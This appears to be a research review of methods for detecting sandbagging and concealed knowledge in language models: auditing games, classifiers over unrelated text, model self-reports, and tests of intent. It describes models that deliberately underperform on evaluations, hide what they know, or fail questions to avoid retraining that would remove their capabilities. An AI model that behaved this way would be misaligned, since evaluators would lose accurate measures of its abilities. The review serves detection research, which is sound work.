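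The games involved only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, which is too few to estimate error rates. They also used password-locking as a simple stand-in for intent. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it may teach a reflex without giving the model any understanding that it is underperforming. A model that reasons about when to hide its abilities could be easier to catch, because it may write its reasoning down, or harder, because it could adapt.

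### Looking for concealment in unrelated text

In an audit, a tester may not know which subject a model is hiding. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) asked in *Seamless Deception* whether a model that conceals what it knows about one subject writes differently about everything else. They trained or prompted three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to hide their knowledge of a subject such as athletes or wars. They then collected short stories from these models and from the unmodified ones, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of stories apart.

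The classifier was 98% accurate at recognising stories from models trained to conceal, but only 63% accurate for models prompted to conceal. Guessing would give 50%. Ten computer science students scored 70% for the trained models and 64% for the prompted ones, though they seldom agreed about individual stories.

The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the classifier may have been detecting damage from training, which had made the stories less fluent and more repetitive. The honest models in the comparison had received no extra training. A better control would be a model with the same amount of training on something harmless.

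Prompted concealment became harder to detect as models grew. On Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, even when trained on stories by the same model. It gave every story the same label, and a larger classifier did not help. By contrast, trained concealment remained easy to detect in Qwen3 models of every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters.

Ashok and colleagues see this as evidence that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. Another explanation is that larger models follow instructions more precisely. If a prompt says to hide facts about athletes, a model that follows it precisely would not change a story about a lighthouse, so the classifier would have nothing to detect. Either way, an auditor cannot assume a large model is hiding nothing just because its text on other subjects looks ordinary.

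### Asking a model about its own concealment

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it is hiding anything. In an appendix to *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging and related behavior, including whether they had learned to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Unmodified Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 of the 11, and Llama-3.1-8B on 6. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no false confessions.

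A true confession is less useful as evidence when an unmodified model falsely confesses to the same thing. Cedar and Oak both correctly admitted to strategic underperformance, but unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, the model they came from, gave the same answer to the same question. Oak also correctly admitted to sandbagging on security challenges, and again the original model had said yes. A tester could not have used these confessions to tell whether the red team had changed the model.

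The answers also depended on small changes of wording. In another set of questions, Llama-3.3-70B reported having a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". On questions about four other kinds of hidden behavior, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Self-reports may therefore be more useful with some models than others, but a low rate of false confessions doesn't show that a model would report hidden behavior it did have, because a model that always answered no would never falsely confess either.

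### What would support a claim of intent

If a model underperforms because of signs that it is being evaluated, its performance should improve when those signs are removed. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts designed to heighten evaluation awareness increased underperformance. But tests also differ from ordinary use in format and tone, which may affect the results, since even a blank picture can change how often a model refuses. A tester should therefore keep the questions identical, change only the signs of evaluation, and compare the effect with that of equally unusual text unrelated to evaluation.

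A censored model that gives every user the official account of 1989 would not meet this criterion. It might be withholding the truth as a policy, but the policy applies equally to users and evaluators, so the withholding is not aimed at an evaluation.

The choice of questions can also create a false impression of intent. Cooney and colleagues examined a set of answers about hazardous knowledge in which a model had chosen the official answer under several harmless framings but a different one under a harmful framing. The set's creators had labelled these changes as lies. An automated checker disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest answers. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been reasonable answers to faulty questions, on which a model could easily change its answer.

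A second sign of intent is that performance recovers when the incentives change. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model has answered 10 data-analysis questions correctly and learns that answering more than 10 correctly will lead to training that removes capabilities useful for sabotage. To stay in use, it needs to get the next question wrong. The test is meant to reveal a readiness to sandbag, since the model's true ability on any other evaluation may be unknown.

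A prompt that explains why a low score would be useful comes close to asking for one. A model might comply as it would with any instruction, or it might be distracted by the story. Reversing the incentive would help to rule out distraction. Suppose a model normally gets 70% of the questions right but drops to 50% when told that high scores lead to retraining. If it also drops to 50% when told that low scores lead to retraining, the talk of retraining is probably distracting it. If it stays near 70%, it is responding to the incentive, though perhaps only because it has inferred what the prompt's writer wants.

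Written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. Two of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained failed maths questions in English but not in other languages. These two reasoned explicitly about sandbagging on 94% of maths questions unlike those in their training, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. This is better evidence of a general policy than a password-locked model provides. By comparison, one of the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to treat every user as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

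A language model that read the whole conversation, including the reasoning, detected lies by Cooney's trained models with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The study's design partly explains this figure, because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also note that the models had learned from written examples of such reasoning, so their stated reasoning might not reflect how they reached their answers.

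Models can also state a plan to sandbag and not follow it. In programming tasks, *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* found models that wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then produced correct code. To test whether a stated plan affects the answer, a tester could delete it from the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether wrong answers become right. As a control, the tester should delete an unrelated passage of the same length, since any interruption might change the answer.
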